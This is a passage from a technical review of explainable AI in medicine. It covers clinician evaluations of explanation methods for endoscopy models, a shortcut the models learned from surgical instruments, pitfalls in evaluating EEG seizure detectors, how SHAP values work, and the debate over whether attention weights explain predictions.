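Here $A_k$ is a map of where unit *k* in the chosen layer responds, and $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of that unit's activity on the network's score for a polyp. Bright areas in the heatmap raise the score. Earlier research had found that doctors cared more about understanding the analysis than about automatic text, so the heatmaps addressed something doctors had asked for. Hicks and colleagues do not report testing whether doctors understood the heatmaps.

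The remaining system comes from *Assisted and Incremental Medical Diagnosis Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a five-page workshop paper by Monteath and Sheh (2018). It is meant to help a doctor reach a diagnosis step by step, so its explanations have to make sense while test results are still missing. The other four systems don't have this problem because each starts from a complete image or record.

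### Five gastroenterologists judge three methods

Three of Mimir's developers later helped carry out the kind of test that Mimir had lacked. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to separate normal from abnormal endoscopy images. The network correctly classified 95% of held-out images and 88% of 100 images from other datasets. They then sent explanations of its output and a nine-question questionnaire to five gastroenterologists, all experienced endoscopists with some knowledge of machine learning.

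The explanations came from three methods, Grad-CAM, TCAV and CRP. Grad-CAM marks where in the image the evidence lies but doesn't identify what is there. TCAV and CRP work with concepts, such as "polyp" or "instrument". For TCAV, the researchers collect example images of a concept, find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates them from other images, and test how sensitive the output is to a shift in that direction. This gives a score for a whole group of images. CRP is based on the assumption that single units stand for single concepts, and it produces a separate heatmap for each concept. The team also used CRP to sort the network's predictions into typical cases, called prototypes, and showed these as maps and as matrices.

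| Explanation | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 4 | Doctor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | positive | positive | mixed | negative | positive |
| CRP heatmaps | negative | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| TCAV scores | positive | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| Prototype maps and matrices | positive | positive | negative | for developers only | positive |
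| Preferred | Grad-CAM | prototype matrices | Grad-CAM or CRP, depending on use | none | Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together |

The doctors wanted different things. Several found the CRP heatmaps too complicated for the clinic and asked for as little information as possible. The prototype maps were hard to interpret, and some pictures were too small to examine. One doctor thought the TCAV chart gave too little information. Another pointed out that a network may correctly rely on details a doctor would ignore, in which case a heatmap could reduce trust in a correct result. Doctor 4 wanted no explanations during a procedure and thought they would be more useful to scientists.

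The most troubling result concerns instruments, which appear in many endoscopy images but are not evidence that a patient is healthy. TCAV rated the concept as insignificant, as the doctors would have expected, and overall they received the TCAV charts well. The CRP heatmaps suggested instead that the network was using instruments as a sign of a normal image. To test this, Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, which confirmed that the network had a serious fault that the sensible-looking TCAV result had hidden. Two of the three doctors who liked the TCAV scores disliked the CRP heatmaps, so doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which explanation is correct.

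Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods do not meet the requirements for clinical use but can help developers, as the instrument test shows. They recommend using sharper images with more detailed annotations, and working with gastroenterologists to choose additional concepts, such as the surface structure of a polyp. The separate CRP heatmaps could be combined into one picture with a colour for each concept. They also want standard numerical measures of explanation quality, and advise developers to establish who will receive an explanation, and in what setting, before building it into a product.

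Five people's answers to a questionnaire about still images can't show what gastroenterologists in general need. The study also recorded the doctors' opinions rather than their diagnoses, so a method they disliked might still have improved their decisions. But the objection that there is no time to study several heatmaps during a procedure doesn't depend on the sample size.

### What a useful explanation has to contain

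Tests with users are still far from routine. Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, reviewed 43 journal articles published between 2023 and 2025 and found that only 44%, or about 19, proposed validation centred on human users. Fewer may have carried it out. The share across the field may also be lower, because the reviewers chose the 43 articles they considered most significant from 86 relevant ones and discarded those that contained "imprecisions".

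Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, distinguish three levels of explainability. At the technical level, a heatmap or a list of weights shows which inputs influenced a prediction. At the clinical level, the system expresses those influences as findings that doctors recognise, such as the shape of an ulcer. At the human-centred level, researchers test whether the intended users understand the explanation, trust the system to the right degree and make better decisions. They argue that only such tests establish clinical usefulness, and most published systems have not had one. By these definitions, Mimir's heatmaps are technical, while the heart measurements, drug lists and named mammogram units are clinical because they use terms that doctors already know. None of these four systems reached the human-centred level.

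According to Baydili and colleagues, an explanation for a clinician should identify the evidence behind the output, convey how uncertain the output is, disclose the system's relevant limitations, and make clear how the result bears on the decision at hand. A Grad-CAM heatmap provides only part of the evidence and meets none of the other requirements. Zheng's regressions provide all the evidence, and a logistic regression can easily report a probability too. But a cardiologist would still need to know that the model learned from 100 people and one competition's definitions of disease, and what to do with a borderline score. Patients instead need a plain account of what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options.

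An explanation can use medical terms and still be wrong. Baydili and colleagues discuss a system that writes descriptions of bowel polyps. On some features its descriptions agreed almost perfectly with those of experts, with a coefficient of 0.957, but on others agreement was as low as 0.167. An endoscopist who relied on its description of one of the weaker features could be misled. Baydili and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the accuracy of explanations separately from the accuracy of diagnoses.

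Researchers have tested some newer systems with their intended users. In one study, 77 endoscopists raised their diagnostic accuracy from 70.6% to 79.6% with ENDOANGEL-ED, and they rated it more trustworthy than a comparable system without explanations. In a randomised crossover study of pancreatic lesions, in which each participant worked under more than one condition, novices' accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.90 with AI help, and adding information about the model's reasons made experienced endoscopists less sceptical. These results are better than one would expect from the five gastroenterologists. However, as in many of the imaging studies, the accuracy gains are measured against working without AI, so they may come from the predictions rather than the explanations. The studies show an effect of the explanations only on trust and acceptance, which can also rise when the AI is wrong.

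Baydili and colleagues propose trials that compare predictions presented alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. They also suggest recording how often doctors overrule the system and how disagreements between doctors and the system affect patient safety.

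## From reviews to seizure detection, 2021 to 2025

The 2019 gastroenterology review had listed poor and scarce data as one of three barriers to clinical use, and Adadi alone wrote a survey on the problem, *A survey on data-efficient algorithms in big data era* (2021). It contrasts the datasets behind famous successes with what most fields can collect. AlphaGo, for example, the program that beat human champions at Go, trained on more than 38 million positions. The survey sorts the remedies into four groups: algorithms that learn without labels, artificial data, transfer of knowledge from fields with plenty of data, and changes that let an algorithm cope with small samples. In *Artificial Intelligence and COVID-19* (2022), Adadi, Lahmer and Nasiri reviewed the reviews of AI research on the pandemic, which had multiplied along with the research.

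Seizure detection has the same shortage of labels. More than 50 million people have epilepsy, and specialists still mostly read EEG recordings by eye. Labeling the recordings this way is slow because they are long and have many channels.

### Two papers and a thesis

Adadi wrote both seizure papers with Ghita Amrani and Mohammed Berrada. The title of the first, from 2024, as listed on her page on the bibliography site CSAuthors, describes an explainable "hybrid" deep network that separates seizures from other EEG activity and localizes them. The title of the 2025 paper adds an attention mechanism and self-supervised pre-training. Localization therefore seems to date from the first paper, and attention and pre-training from the second. The 2024 title names no explanation method, so it doesn't show when they began using SHAP.

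Amrani's 2025 thesis combines all these parts. The performance figures below come from the thesis and may differ from the results in either paper, since the papers may have used other settings or data.

### From electrodes to an alarm

An EEG recording is a table of voltages with one row per channel. A common format samples 19 electrodes 256 times a second, which gives 4,864 numbers per second. Amrani feeds the signals to the network with little preprocessing.

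The first layers are convolutional. Each slides a small set of learned weights, called a filter, along the recording and computes

$$y_t = \sum_{c}\sum_{k} w_{c,k}\,x_{c,\,t+k} + b$$

where $x_{c,t}$ is the voltage on channel *c* at moment *t*, the *w* are the filter's weights and *b* is a constant. A filter might give a high output when a sharp spike appears on several neighbouring channels at once. Amrani uses these layers to capture relations between electrodes.

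A seizure also develops over time, so the model includes a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM). This kind of recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and stores a running set of numbers as its memory, with learned "gates" that control what it keeps and what it drops. The bidirectional version processes the sequence both forwards and backwards and joins the results, so its description of each moment, $h_t$, reflects what came before and after. However, the network cannot classify any part of a segment until the segment ends.

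Attention then decides how much each description counts. In its usual form,

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where $s_t$ is a learned score for moment *t*. The weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1, and a final layer turns the weighted sum *c* into a probability of seizure. Weights on moments can show when a seizure happened. To show where it happened, a model needs weights on channels, as in *A channel-wise attention-based representation learning method for epileptic seizure detection*, which uses them to display how much each lobe of the brain contributes to each type of seizure. The abstract of Amrani's thesis credits attention with helping to localize seizures but doesn't give its form.

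### Pre-training on unlabelled recordings

In self-supervised pre-training, a network is first trained on a task whose answers come from the data itself. The earlier seizure model in *Self-Supervised Graph Neural Networks for Improved Electroencephalographic Seizure Analysis* (2021) learned to predict the next stretch of signal. Amrani instead altered the recordings to imitate natural physiological variation while keeping the signal's basic structure. Networks trained on altered signals typically learn either to identify the alteration or to represent the original and the altered copy similarly. Both tasks teach them regularities of EEG without seizure labels. Amrani then trained the network on labelled recordings, using only 30% of them in one experiment.

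| Dataset | Patients | F1 | Accuracy | Performance with 30% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | children | 94% | 92.8% | above 90% |
| Siena | adults | 92.5% | 92.7% | above 90% |
| Helsinki | newborns | 87.8% | 86.4% | above 82% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), so it is low if either one is low. It is unclear from the abstract whether the last column refers to F1 or accuracy.

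The small drop in performance with 30% of the labels is encouraging, because labelling takes a lot of specialist time. But it doesn't show how much the pre-training helped, since 30% of the labels might have been nearly enough without it. Testing that would require training the same network on the same 30% without pre-training, and the abstract doesn't include that comparison.

### How often would an alarm be right?

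The CHB-MIT figures reveal something about the test data. Suppose that both come from one pooled set of segments and that F1 refers to the seizure class. Let *T* be the share of all segments that the model correctly labels as seizures, and *E* the share it gets wrong. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T+E} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{F_1\,E}{2(1-F_1)} = \frac{0.94 \times 0.072}{0.12} = 0.564$$

At least 56% of the segments must then be seizures. The same calculation gives a minimum of 45% for Siena and 49% for Helsinki. If Amrani averaged the scores over patients or over both classes, the calculation doesn't apply.

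Researchers often discard most of the non-seizure segments so that a network doesn't learn to predict "no seizure" every time. This makes sense in training, but in testing it makes a detector look much better than it would on a ward, because few ordinary segments are left to cause false alarms. The table shows the results for an imaginary detector on 10,000 segments. The detector has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92%, so it raises no alarm on 92% of the segments without a seizure.

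| Share of segments with a seizure | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,580 | 320 | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| 1% | 93 | 792 | 11% | 19% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 28 | 798 | 3% | 7% | 92% |

When seizures make up 60% of the data, the imaginary detector comes close to the thesis's results on CHB-MIT. At 1%, only about one alarm in ten is correct, although the detector is the same and its accuracy is almost unchanged. A real system could do better by smoothing its output and ignoring very short alarms.

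Seizures may make up even less than 1% of a recording. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, tested 28 detectors on 4,360 hours of continuous EEG from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. Three specialists had marked 398 seizures. If each lasted two minutes, seizures would fill about 0.3% of the recordings, even though every patient had at least one seizure during their stay.

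The best detector had an F1 of 32%. It found 37% of the seizures, 29% of its alarms were correct, and it raised 1.34 false alarms a day. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an alarm counted as a hit if it overlapped a real seizure at all or was up to 30 seconds early or 60 seconds late. For 15 of the 65 patients, all five top detectors scored zero. Nearly all the developers had reported far higher scores on data they had chosen themselves.

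Nothing indicates that Amrani's model was among the 28. Dan and colleagues also scored whole seizures, while the thesis probably scored segments, so the gap between 94% and 32% doesn't measure how much the model's performance would drop in the competition. But developers could train on CHB-MIT and Siena, and the organisers supplied code to convert both to the competition's format, so the results give reason to doubt that success on those datasets carries over well. The entrants were not unusually weak, since a commercial program, Encevis 1.7, had reached an F1 of 44.1% in an earlier study with comparable patients and slightly more permissive scoring.

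It also matters how a team divides its patients between the training and test sets. One child's seizures tend to resemble each other, so if segments from that child are in both sets, a network can score well by learning the child's pattern, which doesn't help with other patients. According to *A channel-wise attention-based representation learning method for epileptic seizure detection*, most existing methods are tied to particular patients in this way and do badly on unknown cases. The abstract of Amrani's thesis doesn't specify how the patients were divided or whether the test classes were balanced. It also doesn't mention training on one of the three datasets and testing on another, which would have been a form of external validation.

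### How SHAP divides a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are EEG channels and the payout is the model's output. The share of channel *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

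*F* is the set of all channels, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when it has only the channels in *S*. The bracketed term is the change in output from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the channels in *S* come before *i* in a random ordering of all the channels, so SHAP gives each channel its average contribution over all orderings.

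A hypothetical model with two channels, A and B, outputs 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A receives 0.4 and B receives 0.3. Adding these to the starting value of 0.1 gives the full output, 0.8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: an absent input gets zero, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input matters as much or more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three properties.

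Still, the result hides an interaction, as LIME's explanation of model B did. SHAP splits the joint effect of the two channels equally between them, so removing A lowers the output to 0.2 rather than the 0.4 expected from the SHAP values. A second model with outputs of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 has no joint effect but the same SHAP values.

The nineteen channels of a real recording form 524,288 different groups, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of those groups. A trained network also can't run with a channel missing, so the software has to fill the gap, usually with data from other recordings. The common shortcut treats the channels as independent, but neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same brain activity, so the network can receive combinations of signals that no patient would produce.

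### Agreement with doctors about location

Amrani's abstract reports that attention and SHAP both agreed strongly with clinical annotations and precisely located the seizures, including which side of the brain they were on. The abstract doesn't give a score for this agreement or explain how Amrani measured it.

Other studies have made such comparisons. In *Interpretable Multimodal EEG-ECG Framework for Neonatal Seizure Prediction and Patient-Adaptive Transfer Learning* (2025), each input to the model yields 4,180 SHAP values. The researchers average these over three segments recorded before a newborn's seizures and reduce them to one number per channel. They set negative numbers to zero, rescale the rest so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and compare the resulting map with the locations that clinicians reported. The rescaling can mislead because one channel always ends up at 1,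 even if it barely differs from the others, so the map will seem to show a focus whether or not the model relies on one. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Obtain Efficient Seizure-Detection Models* instead examines how close the channels with high SHAP values are to the known focus of each patient's seizures.

Either kind of comparison needs a baseline. If the annotation only gives the side of the brain, a random choice between left and right will match it half the time. If it covers five of 19 channels, a channel picked at random will fall inside it about a quarter of the time. Always choosing the channel with the largest waves might do better, without using the model at all.

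If the agreement beats all these baselines, the explanations are plausible, but they may still not be faithful. A seizure on the left side of the brain may come with twitching muscles that disturb the electrodes on one side of the scalp. A network that had learned to detect the muscle activity could produce a map that highlights the correct side, and doctors would approve of it. A map that disagrees with the annotation may also faithfully show that the network relies on the wrong thing, as the heatmaps of endoscopy instruments did.

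### Is attention an explanation?

SHAP at least estimates how the output changes when the inputs do. Attention weights come from inside the model, and researchers, mostly those who work on text, have disputed since 2019 whether these weights explain anything.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace proposed two tests of whether attention explains a prediction. Inputs with high attention weights should also matter by other measures, such as how much removing them changes the output, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The weights often failed both tests. Shuffling them at random frequently changed the output very little, and the researchers could construct quite different weights that gave the same prediction.

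The equations for attention suggest how this can happen. If two moments have nearly the same description *h* because the BiLSTM has spread information between them, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the sum *c*. A high weight on one moment also doesn't mean that the network relied on the voltages at that moment, since $h_t$ contains information from the whole segment.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found that the constructed weights worked less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes their other experiments. On some datasets, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention, which gives little reason to read much into the weights. But when they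 moved learned weights into a simpler network, it did significantly better than the same network trained on its own, so the weights did carry useful information. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises their position as the view that attention can be one explanation among several, and adds that no theory has yet settled the debate in favour of either side.

That is a reasonable defence of attention in general, but it gives little help to a doctor looking at one map. If several sets of weights fit the same prediction, the doctor needs to know whether the set on the map reflects the evidence the network depends on. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people compared a model's attention before and after researchers trained it to focus on sensible words. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 18.0%,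 with the rest draws. Yet finding the most influential word by going down the trained model's list of weights took about 17 tries, which was worse than searching at random.

The network in *Effiformer*, a later seizure project, contains attention, but its developers chose not to use the attention weights as explanations and rely on SHAP alone. Amrani uses both attention and SHAP. Agreement between the two maps is mildly reassuring, but both could also agree with the doctors and still fail to reveal a shortcut the network has learned.

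A channel-removal test would provide better evidence. The researcher ranks the channels by importance in the explanation, replaces the top one with a neutral signal and runs the network again, then repeats this with the top two, the top three and so on. If the explanation is faithful, the predicted seizure probability should fall faster than when the researcher removes channels in random order, and much faster than when the least important go first. Serrano and Smith ran an equivalent test on text in 2019. They often had to delete many of the highly weighted words before the model changed its decision, although the words with the most weight generally mattered more than those with the least.

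One weakness of this test is that a recording with a blank channel is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the blank itself. Another is that the network could in principle reconstruct the missing channel from the other 18. In the format that Dan and colleagues used, each channel shows one electrode minus the average of all 19, so the channels always add up to zero. Researchers can reduce the first problem by trying several replacements, such as a quiet stretch from the same patient, and the second by removing the electrode before computing the average.
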